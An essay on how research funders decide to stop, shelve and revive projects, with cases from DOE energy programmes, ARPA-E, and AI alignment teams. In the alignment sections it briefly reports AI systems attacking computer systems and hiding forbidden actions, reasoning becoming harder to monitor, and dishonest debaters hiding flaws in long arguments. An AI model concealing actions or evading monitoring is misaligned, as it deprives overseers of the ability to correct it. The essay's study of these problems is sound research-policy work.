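A magnetohydrodynamic (MHD) generator makes electricity without a turbine. Engineers burn coal at well over 2,000°C, add a potassium compound so that the gas conducts electricity, and blow the gas through a strong magnetic field, which drives a current through it. The exhaust is still hot enough to run an ordinary steam turbine, so the plant should get more electricity from each tonne of coal. The hard part was building a channel whose walls could survive for thousands of hours in gas full of molten ash.

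The US Department of Energy (DOE) spent $1.02 billion, in 1999 dollars, on magnetohydrodynamic (MHD) power generation. According to the National Research Council, Congress appropriated nearly 45% of this between 1982 and 1993, although DOE requested funding for MHD only once in those years. The programme produced no direct benefits and only limited knowledge.

The roughly $560 million spent before 1982 was a research bet that failed, and a good portfolio includes some of those. Most of the later $450 million was spent because the work stopped too late. That money could have funded, almost forty times over, the three building projects that produced nearly all the savings in DOE's efficiency programme, though nobody could have known in advance which projects those would be.

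MHD probably survived because its benefits were local. The main test sites were in Butte, Montana, and Tullahoma, Tennessee. The programme's budget of under $40 million a year mattered a lot to those towns but very little to legislators from elsewhere. DOE could leave MHD out of its budget request, but only Congress could end it. The National Research Council thought that a public review in which experts recommended closure would have made it politically harder for Congress to keep funding the programme.

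### The Clinch River Breeder Reactor

A breeder reactor makes more fuel than it consumes by turning the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors barely use, into plutonium. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected utilities to build so many reactors that uranium would run short. It planned a demonstration breeder of about 375 MW on the Clinch River near Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

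| Year | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|
| 1971 | About $400 million |
| 1972 | About $700 million |
| 1974 | About $1.7 billion |
| 1981 | About $3.2 billion |
| 1983 | About $4 billion |

Overall prices rose about two and a half times over this period, so the real cost went up about fourfold. Auditors at Congress's General Accounting Office thought the total could reach $8 billion.

Electric utilities had promised about $257 million, which was more than a third of the 1972 cost estimate but only about 6% of the 1983 one. That amount stayed the same while taxpayers covered the overruns, so the people best placed to judge whether the country needed breeder reactors had little to lose by supporting this one.

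President Carter began trying to cancel the reactor in 1977. He worried that a plutonium industry would make it easier for other countries to build nuclear weapons, and his officials thought the design was out of date. Congress kept funding the project. President Reagan backed it after 1981, as did Howard Baker of Tennessee, then the Senate majority leader. Supporters argued that France and the Soviet Union were ahead, and that stopping would waste the money already spent.

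Meanwhile the reason for the reactor was disappearing. Growth in electricity demand slowed, utilities cancelled dozens of ordinary reactors, and uranium became cheap. Environmental groups allied with conservatives who disliked subsidies to fight the project every year. On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against giving it more money. By then the government had spent $1.5–1.7 billion, depending on the account. It had a cleared site and a lot of expensive equipment, but had not built the reactor.

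A cost milestone could have helped. If Congress had agreed in 1971 to vote again on the whole project whenever the cost estimate rose by more than half, it would have had to vote in 1972, in 1974 and at least once more by 1981. But it would almost certainly have voted yes in 1974, just after the oil embargo. Congress would also have needed a milestone based on outside conditions, such as a uranium price below which the government would stop. The coal liquids programme needed a similar milestone for the price of oil.

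### How ARPA-E changes projects

ARPA-E, the energy agency whose directors often overrule reviewers when they choose projects, also watches those projects closely once they start. Its average award was $2.3 million, so it was never dealing with anything like Clinch River. Each project team reports every quarter, and the programme director gives the project a colour:

- Green means that it is on track.
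- Yellow means that it has missed milestones but can recover.
- Red means that it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

The National Academies found that directors rated projects green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The next table shows how projects' ratings tended to change from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
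|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

ARPA-E has no rule that ends a project automatically, and the table helps to explain why. Of every 100 projects rated red, 66 are still red a quarter later, and a rule that ended projects after two red quarters in a row would end them all. If the same odds applied again, about 22 of those 66 would otherwise have improved by the following quarter, though some might have improved only because the director had relaxed the milestone.

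Directors often change milestones. When a team misses one, the director tries to find out why, and may lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. When a team hits its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any change is higher because the agency's database did not reliably record edits to existing milestones. On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million.

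ARPA-E ended 25 projects early, about 6% of the 440 projects in that part of the analysis, or 11% of the 234 that had finished by the end of 2015. All but three of the 25 had a red rating at the end. If each had stopped halfway through an average award, the agency would have saved about $29 million, or 3% of the roughly $1 billion it had awarded to the 440 projects. Ending projects early therefore frees little money, and any large gain from this style of management has to come from improving the projects that continue.

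*Know when to fold ’em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study when staff abandon a project, shrink it, or expand its budget or timetable. Staff often modified projects, especially their timetables, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timetable had been cut were less likely to produce short-term results, such as publications, than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut.

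That last result could mean that staff correctly picked out the weaker projects, or that the cuts disrupted projects that would otherwise have done well. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, although the link between cuts and poor performance favours the first. It is also unclear whether ARPA-E has the right balance between cutting projects and expanding them. If a few projects produce most of the benefit, as in the older DOE programmes, a funder may gain more by giving extra money to the few that do unusually well than by cutting the ones that do poorly.

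### Who should hold the decision

The person who chose a project knows it best but may be reluctant to admit a mistake. By law, ARPA-E's programme directors are responsible for recommending that projects end if they fail to meet expectations, and the head of the agency makes the final decision, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

Directors also leave after about three years, so 70% of projects changed directors at least once. The National Academies found no link between a change of director and early termination. We would expect new directors to end more projects if attachment to one's own choices were a big problem, but with only 25 terminations, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Projects that changed directors showed no visible harm and were more likely to produce a patent application.

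The National Research Council preferred regular reviews by outside experts who receive no money from the programme. Such reviews would have helped most with magnetohydrodynamic (MHD) power, where the Department of Energy had already rightly concluded that the programme should end and needed support. They are less useful for a $2 million project, because a good review can take months. Outsiders can also be wrong when they don't hear from the people doing the work, which was one complaint about how Britain closed its wave energy programme.

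For most grants, it makes sense for the grantmaker who knows the project to recommend whether to stop, for a colleague who did not choose the project to decide, and for outsiders to check the evidence when the sum is large. Continuing after a missed milestone should require a written reason, because a funder who makes no decision will usually keep paying.

### Stopping for political reasons

Funders sometimes end projects for reasons unrelated to their progress. In May 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) cancelled 24 clean energy projects worth $3.7 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Canceling $3.7 Billion in Clean Energy Projects* (2025). In October it ended 321 awards worth $7.56 billion. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025), officials found, after a "thorough, individualized financial review," that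 the projects did too little for the country's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not repay taxpayers. Recipients had thirty days to appeal.

These are ordinary reasons for stopping a project, but the government later acknowledged that it had ended the October awards "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". ABC News' *Trump administration admits grants for clean energy were canceled based on politics* (2026) reported the court filing in July. All 16 affected states had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had called the cuts business decisions.

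Two rulings by Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, have reversed 18 of the 321 cancellations. In January 2026 he ordered DOE to restore nearly $28 million (King 2026, *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states*), finding that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's protection against discrimination. DOE had conceded that the seven grants in the case were comparable to grants it had kept in Republican states (Latitude Media, *A DC judge just gave canceled DOE awards a path forward*). Wright said in April that DOE planned to appeal. In June Mehta reinstated 11 more grants after DOE agreed that it had ended them mainly because of where the recipients were (Farah and Marshall 2026, *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states*).

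Courts have not settled whether recipients of cancelled grants must treat the cancellation as a broken contract and sue for money in a special court, which would make it harder to get the grant itself back. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 6–4 that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably acted unlawfully when it ended billions of dollars of clean energy grants, but it put the ruling on hold so that the agency could go to the Supreme Court (JURIST, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds*, 2026). In another case that month, judges blocked a mass freeze on grants but held that courts cannot force agencies to pay them out (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026).

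DOE had made the cancellations easier than necessary by including a clause in many awards that let the government end them for its own convenience. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* reports that managers knew they could leave the clause out, and that some staff strongly objected to it. DOE offices generally kept it because they had always used it for research grants and thought that following routine would protect them from criticism. ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, which guards against budget cuts by Congress, but some of its awards were still cancelled.

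A private funder is not bound by the Fifth Amendment and can change its mind for any reason the grant agreement allows. The agreement is therefore a grantee's main protection. Go/no-go milestones can be part of that protection if the agreement also bars the funder from stopping a project that is meeting them.

### Three alignment teams that stopped or narrowed

A research team inside a company does not even have a grant agreement. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after creating it.

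OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to help the company meet its safety goals. Leike, however, wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither side said that the research had failed. The team had published early results on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. Like DOE's cancellations, the team's breakup is weak evidence about whether the ideas were sound. It does show that a promise of resources needs a date and an amount that somebody can check, such as a share of computing power for each quarter.

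In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they had done worse than a simpler method in a practical test. The team had invested heavily in these small networks, which rewrite a model's tangled internal activity as a short list of features that people can try to label. If those features matched the concepts the model uses, they should help with practical tasks, so the team tried using them to detect harmful requests, including kinds the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. The team did not rule out returning to the basic research.

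This is close to how a go/no-go decision should be made, since the test was relevant and the simple alternative needed few resources. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that a probe needs examples of what it is looking for, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody thought to look for. A test of how well it detects known things can't measure that.

In December 2025 the same team went further and gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new plan to work directly on safety problems where it has an advantage, and to measure progress by experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, proposes measuring progress with a set of tasks on today's models that stand in for the safety problems researchers care about.

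Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully but now favours research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. He gave several reasons:

- Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor what a model writes may miss more. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.
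- AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.
- A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were making progress.

Only the last of these is about whether the original idea works. The others are about what the company needs now, and they would hold even if full understanding were achievable in ten years.

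An outside funder should therefore be careful about copying the decision. A university group doesn't run a model that millions of people use, so Anthropic's need for better monitoring is a weak reason for that group to change course. The difficulty of the original goal is relevant to the group, however. If both companies have moved their people to short-term work, the long-term work has become more neglected, and a small grant for it may add more than another grant for monitoring tools.

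### Milestones for exploratory research

The National Research Council warned that preset milestones may not suit exploratory research. A team that doesn't yet know what it is looking for can't promise to find it by a set date. If its funding depends on meeting a milestone, it will probably choose one it already expects to meet.

The economist Gustavo Manso, whose work the National Academies cite, makes the same point more formally. Strict termination rules and payment for short-term performance suit research that improves on a known approach. Research into new approaches wastes a lot of effort at the start, so it needs long deadlines and a funder who tolerates early failure. Most alignment research is closer to the second kind.

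To decide when to stop a project, ARPA-E sets milestones and changes them as it learns. This works only if the changes reflect what the team has learned rather than a wish to avoid a red rating. Nobody can tell how often they did, because the agency did not systematically record why it changed each milestone. A funder could avoid this problem by writing one sentence explaining each change before anyone knows the next result.

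For exploratory work the funder and the team can also agree on things other than a result:

- A question, and an experiment that could give an unwelcome answer to it, with a date for running the experiment.
- A simple method to compare the new one with, since DeepMind's team learned more from the linear probe than it would have from testing sparse autoencoders alone.
- The most the funder will spend before somebody reviews the project.
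- Any outside condition that would make the work pointless, such as developers switching to a very different kind of model.
- What the team will publish if the idea fails.

A veteran of several ARPA-style agencies argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that failures should be informative.

AI developers have begun to set research goals in public. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The system had to match what participants in its public bug bounty could find collectively. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date, 1 January 2027, explains how the company would judge the result, and lists its confidence as "moderate". The company recorded the goal as complete on 6 October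 2026. It also keeps the original wording of goals it has finished or significantly changed, so readers can see whether a target moved. The weak points are that Anthropic judged its own success and put no number on its confidence.

### An example for an interpretability project

Suppose a team wants $600,000 over 18 months to develop a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model is hiding something. The grant agreement could set out three stages.

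| Months | Payment | What the team must do | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | $150,000 | Build a first version, and measure how well two simpler methods do: a linear probe, and reading the model's written reasoning | A review decides whether the problem was bad luck or a bad plan |
| 7–12 | $200,000 | Catch at least 10 percentage points more of the hidden answers than the better of the two simpler methods | The project ends, or gets one extension |
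| 13–18 | $250,000 | Repeat the test on a newer model and publish the method | No further grant |

The first stage has no performance target, so the team is free to explore. For the second stage, an outside researcher trains several models to conceal something and keeps the test questions secret. The test has 500 answers in which a model is hiding something and 2,000 honest ones, and each method may raise a false alarm on at most 1% of the honest answers. With 500 answers that hide something, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates between methods is about 6 points. A method that is really 15 points better than its rivals would pass about 95% of the time, while one that is only 5 points better would pass about 5% of the time.

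The rest of the agreement could read like this:

- If the method beats the simpler ones by less than 10 points, the team can have three more months and $50,000 from the final payment, once, provided it first writes down what it will change.
- The team can propose a different milestone at any time before the outside researcher runs the test. The funder keeps both versions and the reason for the change.
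- The grantmaker recommends whether to continue, and a colleague who did not choose the project decides.
- If the project ends, the team gets up to $100,000 for three months of salaries and for writing up what it found.
- If the funder wants to stop for reasons of its own, it can do so only at the end of a stage, on the same terms, and has to say that the research was not the reason.

If three in four such projects failed at month 12, the funder would save at least $112,000 per grant on average, about a fifth of the total. The clearer gain is that several experienced researchers would be free for other work three months earlier, and other teams could learn what didn't work from a published result.

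Concealment that a researcher has trained into a model may be easier to find than concealment that develops by itself, so passing the test at month 12 justifies the next payment but does not show that the method is ready for use. The milestone would also be unfair to a project that aims to explain a model rather than detect concealment. That team could instead write down predictions of how changing one part of the model will affect its behaviour, and an outsider could make the changes and count how many predictions came true.

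## Shelving an idea and reopening it

A funder shelves an idea when it stops paying for an approach that might still work. Someone may try the idea again decades later, and their progress will depend partly on what the last team wrote down and kept. The American government closed its research on fuel from algae carefully and later reopened it on a much larger scale, and the second attempt has now had time to produce results.

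### Fuel from algae, 1978–1996

DOE started the Aquatic Species Program in 1978. At first it mostly funded work on algae that produce hydrogen. In the early 1980s it turned to microalgae, because some of them store oil that can be made into diesel. The researchers envisioned large farms of shallow ponds next to coal-fired power stations, whose exhaust would supply the carbon dioxide the algae need to grow.

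The main difficulty in making fuel from algae was getting enough oil out of each pond, not finding enough land. *A Look Back at the U.S. Department of Energy's Aquatic Species Program* (Sheehan, Dunahay and colleagues, 1998) estimates that 200,000 hectares of ponds could produce a quadrillion British thermal units of fuel, about 1% of the energy the country uses in a year. Researchers in the programme knew that algae short of nutrients fill up with oil, and they spent years looking for a "lipid trigger" that would explain it. They found that starved cells hold more oil but grow so much more slowly that the pond yields less oil overall. Late in the programme they got algae to make two to three times the usual amount of an enzyme involved in producing oil, but the algae made no more oil.

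The pond tests went better. Two 1,000-square-metre ponds in Roswell, New Mexico, ran for a year, and their algae took up more than 90% of the carbon dioxide pumped into the ponds. On the best days the algae grew nearly 50 grams per square metre, the programme's long-term target. But cold desert nights kept the overall average closer to 10 grams, according to Jarvis's *Aquatic Species Program (ASP)* (2008).

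The last cost study, in 1995, estimated that algal oil would cost $186 a barrel with current methods and $59 with optimistic improvements, not counting the cost of extracting it from the cells. Crude oil cost less than $20 a barrel, and DOE expected the price to stay roughly flat for twenty years. Sheehan and colleagues projected that algal biodiesel would cost twice as much as ordinary diesel, even on aggressive assumptions about algal growth.

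In 1995 DOE was under pressure to cut its budget, so it concentrated its biofuel money on one or two areas, mainly ethanol, and stopped funding algae. The algae programme had cost about $25 million in total, or $1.4 million a year. Closing it was sensible on the information DOE had, because algae fuel needed both much better algae and much more expensive oil, and neither seemed likely soon.

### What the programme left behind

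The staff wrote a thorough final report on what they had tried, what had failed and why fuel from algae cost too much. Sheehan and colleagues wanted people to see the report "not as an ending, but as a beginning", and expected interest in algae to return when the time was right.

The living collection did much worse. Over seven years the researchers had gathered more than 3,000 strains, which they narrowed to about 300, partly by choice and partly because some died. They kept the algae alive by moving a little of each culture into fresh liquid at intervals, which works only while somebody keeps doing it. In 1996 they sent what remained to the University of Hawaii. Knoshaug, Jarvis and colleagues (2009), in *Current Status of the Department of Energy's Aquatic Species Program Lipid-Focused Algae*, traced the 51 strains that the programme had studied most closely:

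| Stage | Strains left |
|---|---|
| Well studied during the programme | 51 |
| Moved to Hawaii when it closed | 37 |
| Still alive in 2009 | 23 |
| Growing again at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in 2009 | 19 |

So more than half of the best-studied strains were gone within 13 years, and 14 of them had not even made it to Hawaii.

NREL now freezes algae in liquid nitrogen at −195°C, and had more than 500 strains stored this way by 2014, according to its *Reviving Algae from the (Almost) Dead*. A frozen culture needs very little attention, but staff have to thaw it slowly and in the dark or the cells die. NREL also rescued the programme's paperwork, and by 2008 it had scanned more than 100 of the old reports and put them online.

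The lost strains probably mattered less than one might think, because when DOE returned to algae, researchers collected over 2,000 new strains in about two years and found more than 60 that outperformed the standard production strains. They could do this only because algae are easy to find. Other materials, such as the plutonium or custom-made magnets from an abandoned reactor project, are much harder to replace.

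### The second attempt

By 2008 DOE's oil forecast was badly wrong. Crude briefly passed $140 a barrel that summer, while the optimistic 1995 estimate of $59 for algal oil was about $83 in 2008 dollars. Jarvis listed other changes since 1996, including growing concern about carbon dioxide and enormous progress in genetics. But nobody had shown that algae could grow much faster outdoors, which was the main obstacle recorded when the programme closed.

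Oil companies and the government both returned to algae research. BP, Shell, Chevron and Exxon together announced hundreds of millions of dollars for it. DOE used money from the 2009 stimulus law to set up the National Alliance for Advanced Biofuels and Bioproducts (NAABB), a group of 39 universities, companies and laboratories. NAABB had $48.6 million of federal money and $19.1 million from its partners for 2010 to 2013, according to its *Full Final Report*. In three years it spent nearly three times what the Aquatic Species Program had spent in eighteen.

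NAABB worked on the whole process, from finding strains to refining the fuel. Its economists calculated that its improvements together could cut the cost of algal crude from $240 a gallon to $7.50, but they were relying on a model, and nobody had tested the improvements in large outdoor ponds. Even $7.50 a gallon is $315 a barrel, more than the pessimistic 1995 estimate of about $285, adjusted for inflation. The two figures don't cover quite the same steps, but they suggest that the earlier analysts were too hopeful.

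Sheehan and colleagues had concluded that the biology mattered far more to the cost than the engineering. But NAABB found in its modelling that a new way of turning wet algae directly into oil would cut the cost by 86%, about as much as a better strain would. The first programme had done little work on extraction and conversion, so it was poorly placed to notice this.

Oil prices fell again in 2014, and companies gave up on algal fuels one by one. Solazyme did so in 2016 after about a decade of work, according to *Solazyme Ditches Biofuels (& Name) in a World of Cheap Oil* (Fehrenbacher, 2016). Exxon stayed longest. It withdrew in December 2022, having spent $350 million of the $600 million it promised in 2009, according to The Nation. Its partner Viridos was trying to engineer a strain that would produce 15 grams of oil per square metre outdoors, which its former technology chief considered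 the threshold for a viable business. One strain had reached 10 grams. Viridos filed for bankruptcy protection in April 2025, according to the claims agent Stretto.

Researchers whom Exxon had funded thought it quit too early, and said that success would take billions of dollars and perhaps another twenty years. They stood to gain from more funding, but the 10 grams was real progress. The costs are less encouraging. *Combined Algae Processing (CAP)* (Wiatrowski, Klein and colleagues, 2025) estimates that growing algae would cost $500 a ton or more even if researchers meet future targets, while soybeans sell for about $340 a ton. A ton of algae yields around 125 gallons of fuel at the high end, so the raw material alone would cost at least $4 a gallon. The cheapest designs in the paper therefore turn some of the oil into plastics to sell alongside the fuel.

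Concawe's *Algae to Liquid Biofuels State of Industry and Technology Literature Review*, written for Europe's oil refiners, gives a modelled price of €2.2–3.4 a litre for algae fuel. That price assumes ponds producing 25 grams of algae per square metre a day, but the best ponds so far have produced 18.6. The review article *Microalgae cultivation* reports that no commercial plant makes fuel from microalgae, and that most of the companies that tried have closed or moved to food and other expensive products.

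The obstacle to algal fuels had therefore been reduced, but not enough, and the market was shrinking too. Matthew Posewitz, whose laboratory Exxon funded for eight years, pointed out that with electric cars, mainly ships and aircraft would still need liquid fuel.

### What happened to ethanol

The ethanol that DOE preferred in 1995 was cellulosic, made from straw, wood and other inedible plant matter instead of grain. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel a year by 2022. Dale (2024), in *What happened?*, counted $10 billion of public and private investment and less than 10 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol in 2022, under 0.1% of the goal.

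Three companies built commercial-scale cellulosic ethanol plants in the mid-2010s with help from DOE. By 2022, one was idle and new owners were converting the other two to make biogas, according to Physics Today's *Whatever happened to cellulosic ethanol?* (2022). The chemistry caused some of the trouble, but so did the straw, which arrived with rocks and soil that jammed the machinery, caught fire in storage, and cost too much to haul more than about 80 km. Lee Lynd, an engineer who co-founded one of the failed companies, said that everyone involved had wanted to "go big or go home".

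Cellulosic ethanol has worked better where the raw material is already at the factory. Brazilian sugar mills receive the fibrous part of the cane along with the juice, and one company there has sold cellulosic ethanol since 2014. American corn ethanol plants likewise receive the fibre in the kernels. Output from this fibre rose sharply after the Environmental Protection Agency issued new guidelines in March 2024 for measuring it, according to farmdoc daily. The quantity is small, at roughly 0.1 of the approximately 3 gallons of ethanol per bushel of corn that farmdoc daily (2026) assumes.

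The 2026 requirement for all cellulosic fuels is 1.36 billion credits, each equal to a gallon of ethanol (EPA, *Detailed Fact Sheet*, 2026). That is less than a tenth of the goal set in 2007, and most of the fuel that counts towards the requirement is gas from waste.

DOE's choice in 1995 produced less than it had hoped, but this does not mean that it should have chosen algae, which has produced even less. Both programmes stopped too early in the production chain, without working out how to get a finished fuel from field or pond to customers at a price they would pay.

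### Three other revivals

Algae returned mainly because the price of oil changed. Developers revived three other energy ideas for different reasons.

| Idea | Closed | Main obstacle at closure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molten salt reactors | 1976 | The government preferred another breeder reactor, and engineers had unsolved problems with materials | The preferred reactor failed, and China wanted to use its thorium |
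| Hot dry rock geothermal | Mid-1990s | Too little water flowed between the wells | Oil and gas companies learned to drill and fracture horizontal wells |
| Mirror fusion | 1986 | Hot gas leaked out of the ends, and the magnets needed to stop it were complicated | Simpler designs worked better than expected, and stronger magnets became available |

#### Molten salt reactors

Most nuclear reactors use solid fuel, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested a type whose fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt. The salt works at low pressure and lets operators add fuel without shutting the reactor down. Oak Ridge ran an 8 MW experimental reactor successfully from 1965 to 1969, and engineers then hoped to build a breeder version.

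The Atomic Energy Commission had already chosen the sodium-cooled breeder, the type it later planned to build at Clinch River. It stopped Oak Ridge's molten salt work in 1973 but soon revived it, and its successor, ERDA, ended it in 1976. The engineers had found fine cracks in the metal that held the salt, and radioactive tritium was passing through hot pipes, but they thought they could fix both problems. By the time Congress abandoned Clinch River, cheap uranium had removed the need for any breeder, so nobody reopened the molten salt work.

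The Chinese Academy of Sciences started a molten salt programme in 2011, partly because China has a lot of thorium, which a reactor can turn into fuel. Its 2 MW reactor in the Gobi Desert first sustained a nuclear reaction in October 2023, and engineers added thorium a year later. Xu Hongjie, who led the project, said in 2025 that the Americans had left their research open to everyone and that his team had become the successor. In the United States, Abilene Christian University received a permit in 2024 to build a small reactor with liquid fuel. Kairos Power is building one at Oak Ridge that uses solid fuel and has molten salt only as a coolant.

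The political obstacle is gone, but the engineering problem is only partly solved. The Chinese reactor is a quarter the size of Oak Ridge's. It has gone further than Oak Ridge's by running with thorium in its fuel, but it has not yet shown that the metal will last for decades in a power station.

Oak Ridge also shows the risk of leaving equipment behind. The used fuel salt stayed in its tanks after 1969, and in 1994 staff found that uranium had escaped from it as a gas and collected in a filter. Making the site safe took years of expensive work.

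#### Hot dry rock

Ordinary geothermal plants need underground hot water. From the early 1970s, Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to do without it at Fenton Hill in New Mexico. Engineers drilled into hot granite, cracked the rock with pressurised water, and planned to pump cold water down one well and take hot water from another. The cracks grew in an unexpected direction and missed the second well, so the team had to redrill part of it. In a long test in 1992–93, only about 6 litres of water a second came up, enough for roughly 4 MW of heat. DOE then ended the project.

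The solution came from the shale gas industry, which learned to drill wells horizontally and fracture the rock in many separate stages. Fervo Energy, an American company founded in 2017, used both techniques at a site in Nevada in 2023. In a 30-day test, it achieved a flow of up to 63 litres a second through a pair of wells, ten times the flow at Fenton Hill at a similar temperature. It reported a peak output of 3.5 MW of electricity. Fervo then began work on a much larger plant in Utah, planning to deliver the first 100 MW in 2026.

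This is the clearest case of an obstacle to a shelved idea being removed. Los Alamos needed a better way to connect wells, and another industry spent billions of dollars developing one for its own reasons. Nobody yet knows how quickly the rock will cool over decades of use, and pumping water underground can cause earthquakes, which ended a similar Swiss project in Basel after 2006.

#### Mirror fusion

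Fusion reactors must keep a very hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, away from solid walls. A magnetic mirror does this with a straight tube whose magnetic field is weak in the middle and strong at the ends, where it turns most particles back. The particles that escape carry away too much heat. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tried to plug the ends with additional chambers and large, awkwardly shaped magnets. It spent $372 million on a machine to test this and finished it in February 1986, but had to shut it without ever running it because the government was cutting fusion budgets and preferred the tokamak, a ring-shaped design with no ends.

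Physicists in Novosibirsk carried on with a simpler mirror that used round magnets. By 2015 they had heated its electrons to about 10 million degrees, several times hotter than in Livermore's machines. New superconductors then made much stronger magnets possible. With early funding from ARPA-E, the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a small mirror that uses 17-tesla magnets and produced its first plasma in July 2024. Realta Fusion, a company that grew out of this work, wants to build power plants.

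Stronger magnets only modestly lengthen the time a magnetic mirror holds its plasma. In the simple theory, that time grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the field at the ends and the field in the middle, so doubling the ratio from 10 to 20 lengthens it by only about 30%. The stronger evidence for reopening the idea is that a simple machine could reach temperatures that physicists had thought would need a complicated one. But no mirror has come close to producing more energy than it uses, so an obstacle remains, though a different one.

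### Re-testing a discredited idea

Most people would put cold fusion in a different category, because the original evidence was discredited. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a cell with a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Other laboratories could not repeat the result, and within a year most physicists had dismissed it.

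In 2015 Google began funding about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion, at a cost of roughly $10 million over several years. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reports that the teams tried three of the main lines of experiment, with better instruments than were available in 1989, and found no sign of the effect. This did not quite settle the matter, because supporters say the effect needs palladium holding almost one deuterium atom per metal atom, and the researchers found that very hard to reach and keep stable.

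The work also produced better tools for measuring small amounts of heat and for loading metals with hydrogen. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported that loading palladium electrochemically with deuterium raised the rate of ordinary fusion in it by about 15%. The experiment came nowhere near producing useful power, but it was respectable and gave a real result.

Suppose a working version would be worth $10 billion. A $10 million test then pays for itself if it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the effect. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, and supporters of many other discredited ideas could make the same calculation. Google handled this well by setting limits on the work in advance, choosing researchers with no stake in the answer, and publishing what they found.

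### How to close an idea so that someone can reopen it

The cases suggest a procedure that costs little at closure:

1. Record the obstacle, with a number if possible. For algae it would have been that ponds averaged about 10 grams per square metre a day when cheap fuel needed at least 25.
2. Say separately why the funding stopped, since a funder may stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the research.
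3. Name the change that would justify another look, and list every condition that has to hold. In 2008 the oil price had risen but the ponds had not improved, so a rule that required both would have recommended a small test and not a rush.
4. Keep the materials in a form that survives neglect, and find out who would look after them.
5. Keep track of the people. The most useful knowledge about why a method failed is often in somebody's memory, and the Fenton Hill and Livermore teams scattered.
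6. When the named change happens, test the old obstacle directly before rebuilding everything around it.

The last step has a weakness, because the diagnosis made at closure can be wrong. NAABB's integrated approach was expensive, but it uncovered the importance of the conversion step, which a narrow test of pond productivity would have missed. A later team therefore needs the raw data, such as tables of pond measurements, as well as the conclusion, so that it can reanalyse the data and check whether biology was to blame.

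Preserving a project's records usually costs little compared with the research. Suppose it adds $12,000 to the cost of closing a $600,000 project, and there is a one-in-twenty chance that somebody will reopen the project. If the records would save that person half the original cost, or $300,000, the expected saving is $15,000, which is more than the cost of preserving them.

### Debate as a revived agenda

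Alignment research already has an idea that stalled and came back. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* in 2018. Suppose an AI gives an answer that depends on 1,024 steps of reasoning, more than a person can check. A second AI says the answer is wrong and points to the half of the argument that contains the mistake. The first AI defends that half, the second halves it again, and after ten rounds only one step is left for the human judge to check.

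The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits rather than arguments in words. A judge that saw only six pixels of a digit identified it correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 89% when two AI systems took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

Two things then slowed the work. Language models in 2018 could not argue well, so OpenAI's researchers had people play the debaters. These trials exposed a deeper problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can find, so the honest debater can only guess which half contains it. In the example above, ten guesses in a row are all right once in 1,024 times, so honesty gives no real advantage.

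Nobody formally closed the agenda, but by early 2021 all three of its inventors had left OpenAI. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues at New York University tested whether short written arguments helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions, and found that they did not.

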